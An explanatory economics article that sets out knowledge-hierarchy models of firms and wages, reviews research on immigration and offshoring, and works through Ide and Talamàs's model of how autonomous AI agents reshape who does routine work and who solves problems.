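# How AI agents change who does which work, how firms are organised and what labour earns, and why this differs from adding workers

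## How do people sort into routine work and problem solving, and why do firms form?

AI agents are computer programs that can complete a piece of work, such as answering a customer, reviewing a contract, or writing and testing code, with little human supervision. The simplest way to study their effect on work is to give them to some people but not others and compare the results. This measures how agents affect individual users, but not what happens when a whole economy has them, because wages, occupations and firms then change as well, even for people who never use agents.

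The same thing happens when a baker buys a faster oven. As long as nobody else has one, she sells more loaves at the going price and keeps the extra profit. Once every baker has the oven, bread becomes cheaper and most of her gain passes to her customers. Some bakers leave the trade and compete for jobs elsewhere, which may lower pay there. A café owner with no oven pays less for bread. Economists say an economy is in general equilibrium when all wages, prices, jobs and firms have adjusted to one another, so that nobody gains by changing plans.

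In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2025), two economists at IESE Business School, worked out a general equilibrium for office and professional work with AI agents. Their earlier draft (2024) described the counterpart of the café owner, a person who never deals with AI but can still become less productive if its arrival pushes her into a less productive firm. Explaining how that could happen requires a model of the economy before AI, and for this they used the existing theory of knowledge hierarchies.

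Luis Garicano began this line of theory with *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), which showed that a hierarchy is a natural way to organise knowledge when it is hard to match problems with the people who can solve them. The people in that model were all alike before they chose what to learn. In *Inequality and the Organization of Knowledge* (2004), Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg let people differ from the start, so that the theory could be used to study pay. Their *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy* (2006) added learning and firms with many layers of management. Fuchs, Garicano and Rayo gave the general solution for firms with two layers in *Optimal Contracting and the Organization of Knowledge* (2015), and Ide and Talamàs use that solution as their starting point.

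### The economy before AI

There are many people, each with one unit of working time and a fixed level of knowledge z between 0 and 1. Every piece of work, say a customer's complaint or a draft contract, contains one problem. Nobody knows its difficulty in advance, and every difficulty between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A person solves the problem and produces one unit of output if her knowledge exceeds its difficulty, and otherwise produces nothing. So z is the share of problems she can solve on her own, and someone with z = 0.6 who works alone produces 0.6 units on average.

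The model assumes that knowledge is tacit, meaning that nobody can write it down as rules, so only the person who has it can use it. This assumption matters because if an expert could put her knowledge into a manual, people could consult that instead of asking her. She also has to sit down with the person who is stuck to find out whether she can solve the problem. Each request takes up a share h of her time, called the helping cost, which lies between 0 and 1 and is the same whether or not she knows the answer.

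People can use their time in three ways. An independent producer attempts problems without getting or giving help. A worker attempts problems first and passes the ones she cannot solve to a solver. A solver attempts no problems of her own and works only on those her workers pass to her. For simplicity, a firm has at most two layers, one solver and her workers.

How many workers can one solver support? A worker with knowledge z gets stuck on a share 1 − z of her problems. A group of n such workers therefore brings n(1 − z) requests, which take h × n × (1 − z) of the solver's time. She has one unit to give, so her span of control is

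n(z) = 1/(h(1 − z)).

She can support more workers when they know more, because they need her help less often. With h = 1/2, she can support two workers who know nothing, four who can solve half of their problems, or twenty who can solve nine in ten.

An example with three people shows why anyone would set up such an arrangement. Suppose again that h is 1/2, and that one of the three can solve every problem while the other two can solve none. If each works alone, total output is 1. If the expert stops producing and answers questions instead, the other two bring her all their problems, each problem takes half of her time, and output is 2. Output doubles because she can help with two problems in the time she would spend on one if she worked alone.

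In practice workers also know something, so they handle the common problems themselves and pass only the exceptions to the solver. The literature calls this management by exception. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, said of his job in 1924, "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions" (quoted by Ide and Talamàs). *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, a survey by Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014), explains why workers should learn the common problems and solvers the rare ones. If a firm's workers know how to solve some rare problems and its solver knows how to solve an equally large set of common ones, swapping the two sets leaves the firm's total knowledge unchanged but means the workers ask fewer questions.

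### Who takes which role, and with whom

People in this economy choose their own roles, and their choice depends on how much a little extra knowledge is worth in each role.

Suppose a person learns to solve one more problem in a hundred. As an independent producer, she produces 0.01 more on average. As a solver, she can apply the new knowledge to the problems of all n of her workers, so her firm produces 0.01 × n more. As a worker, she adds nothing to the output of her own job, because her solver would have solved that problem anyway. She only saves some of the solver's time, which lets the firm take on a few more workers. In equilibrium this saving is worth less than 0.01. Extra knowledge is therefore worth most in a solver and least in a worker, so the most knowledgeable people become solvers and the least knowledgeable become workers.

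Independent producers, if there are any, come from the middle of the knowledge range, because people there wouldn't gain much from help and don't know enough to be worth asking. They exist only when the helping cost, h, is above a certain threshold. Below it, everyone joins a two-layer firm. When people are spread evenly over all levels of knowledge, the threshold is h = 3/4.

More knowledgeable workers are matched with more knowledgeable solvers, which economists call positive assortative matching. Suppose one solver can solve 80% of problems and another can solve 100%. One team has two workers who know nothing, and the other has four workers who can each solve half of the problems (the team sizes follow from h = 1/2). If the better solver takes the larger team, expected output is 4 × 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 5.6. If she takes the smaller team, it is 4 × 0.8 + 2 × 1 = 5.2. A solver's knowledge raises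 the output of every member of her team, so it adds the most output in a large team, and the larger teams are those with more knowledgeable workers.

### What each role pays

Firms compete until none makes a profit, so the wages in a team add up to its output. Write w(z) for the wage of a person with knowledge z, m(z) for the knowledge of the solver who helps workers of knowledge z, and e(s) for the knowledge of the workers whom a solver of knowledge s helps. The two wage conditions are then

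- for a worker: w(z) = m(z) − w(m(z))/n(z)
- for a solver: w′(s) = n(e(s)), where w′ is the rate at which pay rises with knowledge.

A worker with access to a solver succeeds whenever the solver can solve the problem, so her expected output is m(z). She receives that output minus her share of the solver's pay. The condition for solvers comes from a firm that already has its workers and is choosing a solver for them. A slightly better solver raises the firm's output at the rate n. Solvers' pay must rise at the same rate, because if it rose more slowly, every firm would want a better solver, and if it rose faster, every firm would choose a worse one.

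These conditions also explain why pay rises ever faster with knowledge. Better solvers support more people, so an extra bit of their knowledge is worth more. Among workers, the slope of pay is h × w(m(z)), where h is the solver time saved by an extra unit of knowledge and w(m(z)) is the price of that time. Better workers have more expensive solvers, so the time they save is worth more. The slope also jumps upwards at the knowledge level that separates workers from solvers.

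The outcome is efficient, meaning that no other assignment of people to roles and teams would yield more total output. Efficiency in this sense does not require fairness, and an efficient outcome can be very unequal. The result follows from the First Welfare Theorem, a standard result about competitive markets, which applies here because firms compete, everyone can see how much everyone else knows, and people affect one another only through prices. Each wage also equals the output that one more person with that knowledge would add to the economy.

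### A worked example

Suppose that people's knowledge is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that h = 1/2, the same case Ide and Talamàs use for their illustrations. Since h is below the threshold of 3/4, nobody works alone. Everyone with knowledge below some cutoff ẑ is a worker, and everyone above it is a solver.

To find the line, balance the demand for solvers' time against the supply. A worker with knowledge z needs ½(1 − z) of a solver's time. Adding this up over all workers from 0 to ẑ gives ½(ẑ − ẑ²/2). The supply is the number of solvers, 1 − ẑ. Therefore

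½(ẑ − ẑ²/2) = 1 − ẑ, which rearranges to ẑ² − 6ẑ + 4 = 0.

The only solution between 0 and 1 is ẑ = 3 − √5, or about 0.764. Roughly 76% of people are workers and 24% are solvers, or a little over three workers per solver.

The same balance has to hold for every group of workers counted from the bottom, since the least knowledgeable workers go to the least knowledgeable solvers. This gives the matching:

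m(z) = ẑ + z/2 − z²/4.

At z = 0 the formula returns 0.764, the weakest solver, and at z = ẑ it returns 1, the strongest.

Wages take one more step. The slope of a worker's pay is half of her solver's wage, and the solver's wage is what remains of the team's output after the workers have had theirs, n(z)(m(z) − w(z)). Together these give w′(z) = (m(z) − w(z))/(1 − z), and the solution is

w(z) = ẑ − σ(1 − z) + z²/4 for workers,

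where σ is a constant still to be found. (The survey by Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg has the same formula for any h.) Putting this wage back into the team's accounts shows that a solver whose workers have knowledge z earns 2σ + z. A person exactly on the dividing line must earn the same in either role, or people near it would switch. Setting the best worker's wage equal to the weakest solver's wage, 2σ, yields

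σ = (ẑ + ẑ²/4)/(3 − ẑ) ≈ 0.910/2.236 ≈ 0.407.

The wage at the bottom is then 0.764 − 0.407 = 0.357. At the line it is 2 × 0.407, or 0.814 before rounding, and at the top it is 0.814 + 0.764 = 1.578. Four teams from different parts of the economy look like this:

| Worker's knowledge | Workers per solver | Solver's knowledge | Worker's wage | Solver's wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.764 | 0.357 | 0.814 |
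| 0.25 | 2.67 | 0.873 | 0.474 | 1.064 |
| 0.50 | 4.00 | 0.951 | 0.623 | 1.314 |
| 0.764 | 8.47 | 1 | 0.814 | 1.578 |

The fractions of a worker are averages over many similar teams.

Output per person is the sum of m(z) over all workers, ẑ² + ẑ²/4 − ẑ³/12, or about 0.692. If everyone worked alone, it would be the average level of knowledge, 0.5, so the hierarchy raises output by about 38%. Workers together earn 0.429 and solvers 0.264 per head of the whole population, which add up to output per person apart from rounding, as they must when firms make no profit. The third row of the table is also consistent, since four workers produce 4 × 0.951 = 3.806 and earn 4 × 0.623 = 2.492, which leaves 1.314 for their solver.

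Everyone earns more than they would alone, but the gains vary widely. Income rises from 0 to 0.357 for the person at the bottom and from 1 to 1.578 for the person at the top. The person on the dividing line between routine work and problem solving gains the least, only 0.05. Solvers make up 24% of the population and receive 38% of the income.

Before economists added AI agents to the model, they used it to study earlier technology such as email and mobile phones, which lower h by making it quicker to ask for help. If h falls from 1/2 to 1/4 in the example, the dividing line moves up to 0.877 and the best solver's wage rises to 1.821. The gap between the best and the worst paid worker shrinks from 0.457 to 0.303. Someone with knowledge 0.87 drops from solver to worker, and her wage falls from about 1.06 to 0.94. She knows as much as before, but her pay falls because the best experts can now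 help so many people that those just below them no longer work as solvers. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg call this the shadow of superstars.

### Why the hierarchy is usually a firm

The argument so far explains why some people specialise in helping others, but not why they do so inside a firm. A worker who is stuck could instead pay a consultant for help, and Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg showed in 2006 that markets for consulting or referrals can lead to the same jobs and earnings as firms do. This result requires everyone to know how much everyone else knows.

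Clients cannot easily judge a consultant's knowledge, and consultants cannot judge how hard a question is before taking it on. In a 2014 draft of their article, Fuchs and colleagues traced the trouble to people of middling knowledge, who ought to work alone. In a market where people seek advice only after getting stuck, such a person may pose as an expert or pass off her hard leftover problems as easy ones. Advice has to be expensive to deter her from asking for it, and consultants have to pay up front for the right to try a problem to deter her from giving it, so a price charged after the advice is given cannot do both.

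A contract signed before anyone has seen the problem can lead people to sort themselves by knowledge. The expert hires workers in advance, pays each a fixed wage plus a bonus for every problem the worker solves unaided, and keeps whatever is left. More knowledgeable workers choose contracts with a lower fixed wage and a higher bonus. People of middling knowledge choose to be neither workers nor experts, because as workers they would share output they could have produced alone, and as experts they would bear the cost of all the problems they failed to solve. The arrangement resembles a law or consulting partnership, where the partners own the firm and the associates receive a salary and a bonus.

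This case for firms is strongest where helping others takes so much time that some people should work alone. In the worked example, nobody should work alone, so that particular obstacle to a market for advice does not arise.

### Hierarchies in real firms

The best evidence on the shape of actual firms comes from France. *The Anatomy of French Production Hierarchies* (Caliendo, Monte and Rossi-Hansberg, 2015) uses records of manufacturing firms from 2002 to 2007, covering 553,125 firm-years, and sorts employees by occupation into as many as four layers. In the vast majority of firms, higher layers worked fewer total hours and earned more per hour. In firms with four layers, average pay ranged from €16.90 an hour in the bottom layer to €87.66 in the top layer, in 2005 prices.

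Firms that grew by adding a layer then paid lower average wages in their existing layers, while firms that grew a little without reorganising paid higher ones. This follows from a knowledge hierarchy in which firms choose how much their staff know, because staff can manage with less knowledge when there is a new expert above them. A theory in which bigger firms simply pay more would not predict it. However, the records cover occupations, hours and pay, not who asked whom for help, and the researchers had to use wages as their measure of knowledge.

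American law firms come closer to the two-layer model, with partners as solvers and associates as workers. Census data for 1992, summarised in the 2014 survey, show that associates earn more in offices where partners earn more, and that independent lawyers earn amounts between the two, except in some very large cities. The first pattern would appear if good associates worked with good partners, but also if local demand for an office's services were strong. In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard (2016) estimate that the hierarchy raises the industry's production by at least 30%, compared with lawyers in the same office who do not divide the work in this way. They estimate that it also raises the ratio of 95th-percentile to median earnings from 3.7 to 4.8. They call the effect "substantial but not dramatic", because clients' problems are diverse and the solutions are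 usually tailored to each client. The estimates come from fitting a hierarchy model to the data, so they are better evidence of the size of the gain than of whether the model is right.

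## What happens when an economy gains more human workers?

Economists have studied the arrival of new workers for decades, mostly through immigration. Their results are the natural baseline for judging the effects of AI agents, which also increase the amount of work an economy can do.

### The textbook case

Take an economy that makes its output Y from capital K (machines, buildings, software) and labour L:

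Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

A stands for the state of technology. If firms compete, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which here is w = 0.7 × A × (K/L)^0.3. Wages therefore rise with capital per worker, K/L. Labour receives 70% of output and the owners of capital the other 30%.

If the workforce grows by 10% while capital stays fixed, each worker has less equipment to work with, and wages fall by 2.8%. Output and the return on each unit of capital both rise by 6.9%. The higher return attracts investment until capital has also grown by 10%. Capital per worker, wages and the return on capital are then back at their original levels, and the economy is 10% bigger.

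How long this takes depends on how readily capital arrives. Dustmann and Schönberg (2025) warn in *Linking Empirical Evidence to Theory*, a survey of research on immigration and labour markets, that assumptions about the supply of capital can substantially change a model's long-run predictions. They also describe an older theory from trade economics in which wages need not fall. If a country has two industries that sell at world prices, the industry that relies more on the newcomers' kind of labour expands and absorbs them.

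While wages are lower, the people who already lived in the country gain as a group. Economists call this gain the immigration surplus. George Borjas popularised a simple formula for it in *The Economic Benefits from Immigration* (1995):

surplus as a share of output = ½ × s × e × m²

Here s is labour's share of output, e is the percentage by which wages fall when labour grows by 1%, and m is the immigrants' share of the workforce. The first immigrant earns what she adds to output. Each further arrival lowers the wage, until it has fallen by a fraction e × m. All immigrants then earn this lower wage, although all but the last added more than that to output. Natives keep the difference, which averages half the fall in the wage per immigrant.

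With s = 0.7, e = 0.3 and m = 10%, the surplus is ½ × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.1% of output. That is roughly $1 billion in an economy that produces $1 trillion. Much more income moves from native workers to owners of capital (all natives, in this calculation). The workers lose 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9 of output, or 1.9%, and the owners gain 2.0%. Once capital has grown to match the larger workforce, e is zero, so the native workers' loss and the surplus both disappear.

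### More people in a knowledge hierarchy

In a knowledge hierarchy, where workers pass the problems they cannot solve to solvers, the effect of adding workers depends on who they are. The textbook model of the economy leaves this out because it treats all labour as alike.

Suppose first that the population doubles and that the newcomers have the same spread of knowledge as the people already there. They can copy the existing firms, with the same teams and wages. Nobody can then do better by moving, because every possible partner costs the same as before. Demand for solvers' time and its supply both double, so they still balance. With knowledge spread evenly and a helping cost of 1/2, the line between workers and solvers stays at 0.764, and no wage changes.

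Adding human workers changes only the number of firms. In Ide and Talamàs's calculation, 100 million people would form 23.6 million firms, so 200 million would form 47.2 million. This holds only if there is enough work for everyone and nothing else, such as land, runs short. The result corresponds to the textbook economy after capital has caught up.

A different mix of newcomers does change wages. Keep the same economy and add a group equal to a tenth of the native population, none of whom can solve any problem alone. Each of them needs half of a solver's unit of time, so the balance becomes

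0.05 + ½(ẑ − ẑ²/2) = 1 − ẑ.

The dividing line ẑ falls from 0.764 to 0.720. About 4% of natives, the most knowledgeable of the former workers, become solvers. Working through the wage conditions as before gives these results for four natives:

| Native's knowledge | Role before | Role after | Wage before | Wage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | worker | worker | 0.357 | 0.332 |
| 0.50 | worker | worker | 0.623 | 0.613 |
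| 0.74 | worker | solver | 0.795 | 0.817 |
| 1 | solver | solver | 1.578 | 1.596 |

Every native who remains a worker earns less, by 7% at the bottom and by less than 1% near the line. Their earnings fall because solvers' time has become more expensive, even though their solvers are slightly better now that the newcomers go to the weakest ones. Newcomers who could solve every problem would have the opposite effect. They would make help cheaper and raise the line, so some native solvers would become workers.

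Natives as a whole gain about 0.2% of their income in this example. The gain resembles the immigration surplus, but investment does not erode it. It comes from the difference between newcomers and natives and lasts as long as that difference does.

### Do natives change jobs?

The best-known evidence that they do comes from Giovanni Peri and Chad Sparber's *Task Specialization, Immigration, and Wages* (2009). They studied Americans with no more than a high-school education, using census data by state from 1960 to 2000. They scored occupations with O*NET, a US government database of the abilities that each job requires. Less-educated immigrants were concentrated in jobs that require physical strength and dexterity, while natives with similar education did more of the work that depends on speaking and writing English.

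Natives moved further towards communication work in states where the immigrant share of less-educated workers grew faster. Each percentage-point rise in that share went with an increase of about a third of one per cent in natives' supply of communication relative to manual work. Immigrants may choose states where such jobs are already growing, which would distort the comparison. Peri and Sparber therefore predicted immigration from factors unrelated to recent local demand, such as distance to the Mexican border and where earlier Mexican immigrants had settled, and found the same pattern.

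This shift in occupations softened the effect on natives' pay. In the paper's simulations, immigration between 1990 and 2000 lowered the average wage of less-educated natives by 0.3%, and would have lowered it by 1.2% if natives had not been able to specialise. Both figures depend on a model of how the two kinds of task combine, so they are less certain than the shift itself.

This is good evidence that people move to the work in which newcomers compete least. It is weaker evidence for the hierarchy, because a dishwasher who becomes a waiter communicates more but does not take on the problems that other dishwashers could not solve.

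In Dustmann and Schönberg's framework, natives may respond to immigration by changing occupation, moving to another region, staying in education longer or leaving the labour force. Firms may change their capital, technology or products. The framework separates effects on a region from effects on the people who worked there at the start, since a region's average wage can change simply because different people now work there.

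*Labor Supply Shocks, Native Wages, and the Adjustment of Local Employment* (Dustmann, Schönberg and Stuhler, 2017) studies a policy from the early 1990s that let Czechs work in German districts near the border but not live there. The commuters spent most of their pay at home, so the policy gave these districts more workers but little extra demand for local goods and services. For each percentage point that the commuters added to local employment, native wages fell by about 0.13% and native employment by about 0.9%. Almost all of the fall in employment came from firms hiring fewer natives, rather than from natives losing their jobs.

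### Why economists disagree about wages

Economists disagree most about how much immigration lowers the pay of natives with little education. David Card began the modern debate with *The Impact of the Mariel Boatlift on the Miami Labor Market* (1990). In 1980, about 125,000 Cubans left the port of Mariel for the United States, and those who settled in Miami enlarged its workforce by about 7%. Card compared Miami with similar cities and found that the new arrivals had almost no effect on the wages or unemployment of the city's less-skilled workers.

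Borjas objected that comparing cities hides immigration's effect on wages, because workers and capital can move between cities and spread the effect across the country. In *The Labor Demand Curve Is Downward Sloping* (2003), he instead grouped workers across the whole United States by education and work experience. When immigration increased the number of workers in a group by 10%, that group's wages fell by 3% to 4%.

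The other side replies that this method treats some people as competitors who do not compete. A foreign engineer who drives a taxi counts as an engineer in the data, and even in the same occupation immigrants and natives often do different tasks. In *Rethinking the Effect of Immigration on Wages* (2012), Gianmarco Ottaviano and Peri allowed for such differences and estimated that immigration between 1990 and 2006 raised the average native wage by 0.6% in the long run and cut the wages of earlier immigrants, the newcomers' closest competitors, by 6.7%.

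Economists still disagree even about Miami. Borjas re-examined it in 2017 and found that wages had fallen by 10% to 30% for men without a high-school diploma, the group most like the new arrivals. Michael Clemens and Jennifer Hunt replied in 2019 that the survey he used had begun to include more Black men in those same years. These men earned less on average, so the measured wage could fall even if no one's pay did. Borjas's sample was also small, and both problems make the larger estimates hard to rely on.

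Part of the disagreement arises because the two methods measure different things, as Dustmann and Schönberg point out. Comparing regions can capture the total effect of immigration on a group, including the benefit it gets from the arrival of people with other skills. Comparing skill groups within a country shows only how one group fares relative to others. Young workers' wages, for example, can fall relative to older workers' wages while both rise. Card's small estimate and Borjas's larger one could therefore both be right. Overall, the evidence suggests small effects on the average native and larger losses for the newcomers' closest substitutes, but it doesn't settle how many natives are among them.

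### Hiring people who stay abroad

A firm can also gain workers without anyone moving, by forming teams across borders. *Offshoring in a Knowledge Economy* (Antràs, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2006) uses the knowledge hierarchy to study the effects.

The model has two countries of equal population. In the North, people's knowledge is spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the South, it is spread evenly between 0 and α, which is less than 1, so the best southerner can solve only a share α of problems. At first, people can team up only with their compatriots. Then cheap communication and political reform open the border. The model assumes that helping someone abroad takes no more time than helping someone at home, so wages and teams are the same whether southerners stay where they are or move north.

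The weakest northern solvers are usually better than the weakest southern ones, and the South has many people who need help. Opening the border therefore turns some southern solvers into workers and some northern workers into solvers. With α = 0.75 and the helping cost again at 1/2, their equations give the following:

| | North before | North after | South before | South after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
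| Line between workers and solvers | 0.764 | 0.640 | 0.551 | 0.640 |
| Share of people who are workers | 76% | 64% | 73% | 85% |
| Team size of the country's best solver | 8.5 | 5.5 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| Lowest wage | 0.357 | 0.304 | 0.295 | 0.304 |
| Highest wage | 1.578 | 1.826 | 1.062 | 0.924 |

People who keep their roles are affected too, because almost everyone gets a new partner. In the South, every worker who remains a worker gets a better solver. For example, a worker who can solve half of all problems used to have a solver who could solve 74% of them, and now has one who can solve 93%. Southern solvers who remain solvers get less skilled workers than before, because northern firms hire the best ones. These workers need more help, so the solvers' teams shrink.

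In the North, less knowledgeable workers become less productive because they now depend on solvers who used to be workers. Northern workers above a certain level of knowledge (0.57 in the example) get better solvers, because the colleagues who used to work with the very best solvers have become solvers themselves. The less knowledgeable northern solvers get larger teams, while the best get smaller ones, because even the most knowledgeable people who are still workers, anywhere in the world, need more help than the best solvers' old teams did.

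Higher productivity does not always raise pay. In the example, a northern worker with knowledge 0.6 is matched with a slightly better solver, but her wage falls from 0.691 to 0.636 because solvers can now choose among many more workers and charge more for their help. The best southerner also loses because she is no longer the most knowledgeable person available to people in her country.

Antràs and colleagues show that the division of labour can go further. If the South's knowledge is limited enough, or if helping takes little enough time, no southerner remains a solver and every southern worker joins an international team. With a helping time of 1/2, this happens when the best southerner can solve fewer than about 44% of problems. The southern workers then join the weakest northern solvers, whereas in the example above the best southern workers join the best northern solvers.

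Wages at the bottom depend on the same two conditions. When helping takes little time and the South has little knowledge, the least knowledgeable southerners gain and their northern counterparts lose. When helping takes a lot of time and the two populations are more alike, the reverse happens. Some people with little knowledge lose in every case.

World output always rises, by about 3% in the example. Production moves south, and the North exports its solvers' advice in exchange for goods. If trade statistics miss that advice, the North will appear to run a trade deficit that it does not have.

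Two older findings fit the model. Workers in poorer countries tend to earn more at multinational firms than at local ones. Antràs and colleagues explain this by arguing that the better workers join the foreign teams. Earlier research also linked offshoring to rising US wage inequality in the 1980s but not the 1970s. In the model, offshoring widens the wage gap among northern workers only when communication costs are low enough and the South's knowledge is limited enough, so falling communication costs could explain the change. Both findings were known before the model existed, and other theories can explain them, so they are fairly weak evidence for it.

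The model also does not explain why a northern solver would employ southern workers rather than buy from an independent supplier, and it omits local managers between the solver and the workers. *Organizing Offshoring* (Antràs, Rossi-Hansberg and Garicano, 2008) adds these middle managers and makes their skills part of what attracts firms to a country.

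## Who becomes a worker and who a solver once AI agents can do both?

Offshoring gives firms access to foreign workers and solvers with different levels of knowledge. Ide and Talamàs start from the same knowledge hierarchy but give firms access to AI agents, which all know the same amount and can take any role a person can.

### What the model assumes about AI

The economy has a fixed stock of compute, the computing power that runs AI agents. One unit of compute runs one agent for one person's working time. Every agent can solve the same share of problems on its own, written z_AI, which is less than 1. An agent can work alone, work with a solver's help, or be the solver. In each role it does what a person with knowledge z_AI would do.

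Ide and Talamàs call such AI autonomous because it can do work on its own as well as give advice (AI that can only advise has quite different effects). One of their examples is All Day TA, a company whose software does the work of university teaching assistants. A program that suggests a fix when a programmer gets stuck acts as a solver instead.

For simplicity, Ide and Talamàs assume in their 2024 draft that asking an agent for help, or helping one, takes as much time as the same exchange between two people. They also assume that an agent uses the same amount of compute on every problem, however hard. This second assumption was fair for the AI models of early 2024, but later reasoning models use more compute on harder problems.

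The results depend most on two assumptions about compute. The first is that compute is plentiful relative to human time, so there are more agents than people could help or take help from. The second is that compute is scarce relative to the work available, so an agent without a human partner can always find another problem to attempt.

Compute is plentiful when there are enough agents for everyone to work with as many as they can use. People would use the most agents if everyone who knew less than the AI had an AI solver and everyone who knew more supervised a full team of AI workers. In the worked example, with knowledge spread evenly and a helping cost of 1/2, this takes at most 2.25 agents per person, whatever the AI's knowledge level. Ide and Talamàs put the number of Americans in knowledge jobs at over 100 million, so the United States would need about 225 million agents working full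 time. The two cases below need fewer, about 1.04 and 0.79 agents per person.

To support the assumption, Ide and Talamàs cite the exponential growth of computing over two centuries and an estimate by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI models work 10 to 100 times faster than people. Neither figure measures how many agents existing hardware could run, so the assumption is more a forecast than a measurement.

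### Five kinds of firm

Before AI, a firm was either one person working alone or a human solver with human workers. Agents make three more kinds of firm possible. In the table, z is the knowledge of the people who attempt the problems, s is the knowledge of a human solver, and n(z) = 1/(h(1 − z)) is the span of control, as before.

| Who attempts the problems | Who helps | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
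| One person | Nobody | z |
| One AI agent | Nobody | z_AI |
| n(z) people | A person | n(z) × s |
| n(z) people | An AI agent | n(z) × z_AI |
| n(z_AI) AI agents | A person | n(z_AI) × s |

No firm uses AI agents as both workers and solver, because the solver would have the same knowledge as the workers and could not solve any problem they passed to it.

### Why some agents work alone, and what compute costs

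There are more agents than people can work with, so some agents work alone. Each of these produces z_AI on average, which determines the price of compute.

A unit of compute rents for exactly z_AI, the output of an agent working alone. If it cost less, firms could profit by renting compute to run agents alone, and competition would bid the price up. If it cost more, nobody would run agents alone, and the owners of the unused compute would have to lower their price. Agents in teams cost the same, because compute can move freely between uses. A person who knows exactly as much as the AI also earns z_AI, since a firm that had to pay her more would rent an agent instead.

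Agents that work alone also limit which roles people can take. Suppose that z_AI is 0.425 and that a person with knowledge 0.6 is a worker while an agent works alone. If the two swap places, the person produces 0.175 more alone than the agent did. The team still solves the same problems, but the agent gets stuck more often than the person did and takes up an extra 0.0875 of the solver's time. That time is worth less than 0.175 unless the solver earns at least 2, which only the very best solver does, so the swap raises output.

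Now suppose z_AI is 0.85 and someone with knowledge 0.80 is the solver for two people who know nothing. If she swaps places with an AI agent that was working alone, the team's output rises by 2 × 0.05 = 0.10, while the lone producer's output falls by only 0.05.

The equilibrium is efficient, as it was before AI, so no such gains remain. Human workers know at most as much as the AI, and human solvers know at least as much.

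AI agents that serve as workers are therefore the best workers in the economy, while those that serve as solvers are the weakest solvers. Because better workers are matched with better solvers, the most knowledgeable people help the AI workers, and the AI solvers help the least knowledgeable people.

People who know less than the AI still have jobs. If z_AI is 0.85, an agent working alone produces 0.85. If it instead helps two people who know nothing, they produce 1.70, which covers the agent's price of 0.85 and leaves 0.85 for the two of them to share. An agent could do either person's job better, but there are too few agents to do all the work, so firms still gain by employing people. This would change if compute outgrew the available work.

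### Which role becomes cheap

Ide and Talamàs classify AI by the role that people with the same knowledge had before it arrived. Those people were workers in the case of basic AI and solvers in the case of advanced AI. In the worked example, the cutoff between the two is a knowledge level of 0.764.

Basic AI makes routine work cheap. If an AI agent's knowledge is z_AI = 0.425, it costs a firm 0.425, whereas a human worker with the same knowledge cost 0.575 before AI. Cheap workers make being a solver more attractive, so the most knowledgeable of the former workers become solvers.

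For example, someone with knowledge 0.74 was a worker before. She can now supervise 3.48 agents, which produce 2.57 with her help and cost 1.48, leaving her with 1.10. If she worked alone, she would produce 0.74.

Some people who know more than the AI do better working alone than supervising agents. Someone with knowledge 0.5 would keep only 0.26 if she supervised agents, because she could solve few of the problems that they could not. She therefore works alone, which nobody in the example did before AI, and produces 0.5.

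Advanced AI makes help cheaper. If an agent has knowledge z_AI = 0.85, it costs 0.85, whereas a human solver with the same knowledge used to cost about 1.00. Someone with knowledge 0.80 used to earn 0.89 as a solver. She becomes a worker because the agent knows more than she does and costs less than she did. Her own solver is a person, because an agent could help her only with the few problems whose difficulty lies between 0.80 and 0.85.

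Basic AI moves people from routine work into problem solving, and advanced AI moves them the other way. Both results hold however knowledge is spread across people, as long as helping someone takes little enough time that nobody worked alone before AI.

The same AI can be basic in one economy and advanced in another. With a helping cost of 1/4, the old line between workers and solvers lies at 0.877, so an AI that can solve 85% of problems is basic. Ide and Talamàs suggest that if rich countries have better communication technology or more knowledgeable people, the same AI could push people into problem solving there and into routine work in poorer countries, but not the reverse.

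Basic AI always serves as a worker and advanced AI always serves as a solver, but either may do both. In the worked example, AI agents start to act as solvers once they can solve more than two thirds of problems, and at that point they still count as basic. Above that level, the agents act as workers, act as solvers and work alone, all at the same time.

### Working out the cutoffs

The same two conditions determine the cutoffs between roles as before AI. Demand for solvers' time must equal supply, and people at a cutoff must earn the same in the roles on either side of it.

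Start with z_AI = 0.425. People below 0.425 are workers. Let p be the knowledge of the weakest human solver and q the level above which solvers supervise agents instead of people. The human workers need ½(0.425 − 0.425²/2) = 0.167 of solvers' time, so

q − p = 0.167.

A solver at q must earn the same whether she helps people or supervises agents. If she supervises agents, she keeps 3.48 × (q − 0.425). If she helps people, her pay follows the pattern from before AI, when a solver's pay rose one for one with her workers' knowledge. The weakest solver, at p, helps people who know nothing and earns p, which is what she would produce alone. The solver at q helps people with knowledge 0.425, so she earns p + 0.425. Therefore

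3.48 × (q − 0.425) = p + 0.425.

Together the two equations give p = 0.533 and q = 0.700.

With z_AI = 0.85, AI also helps some of the workers. Let x be the knowledge of the best worker with an AI solver. Workers between x and 0.85 have human solvers, whose knowledge runs from 0.85 up to q. Balancing time gives

q − 0.85 = ½[(0.85 − 0.85²/2) − (x − x²/2)].

The weakest human solver knows as much as the AI, so she earns 0.85, and she helps workers at x. Pay again rises one for one with the workers' knowledge, so the solver at q earns 0.85 + (0.85 − x). An AI worker at this level seldom needs help, so one person can supervise 13.33 of them. For the solver at q to earn the same either way,

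13.33 × (q − 0.85) = 1.70 − x.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives x² − 1.7x + 0.4675 = 0. The root below 0.85 is x = 0.345, which makes q = 0.952.

| Role | Before AI | AI at 0.425 | AI at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker with an AI solver | | nobody | 0 to 0.345 (34.5%) |
| Worker with a human solver | 0 to 0.764 (76.4%) | 0 to 0.425 (42.5%) | 0.345 to 0.85 (50.5%) |
| Independent producer | nobody | 0.425 to 0.533 (10.8%) | nobody |
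| Solver for people | 0.764 to 1 (23.6%) | 0.533 to 0.700 (16.7%) | 0.85 to 0.952 (10.2%) |
| Solver for AI agents | | 0.700 to 1 (30.0%) | 0.952 to 1 (4.8%) |

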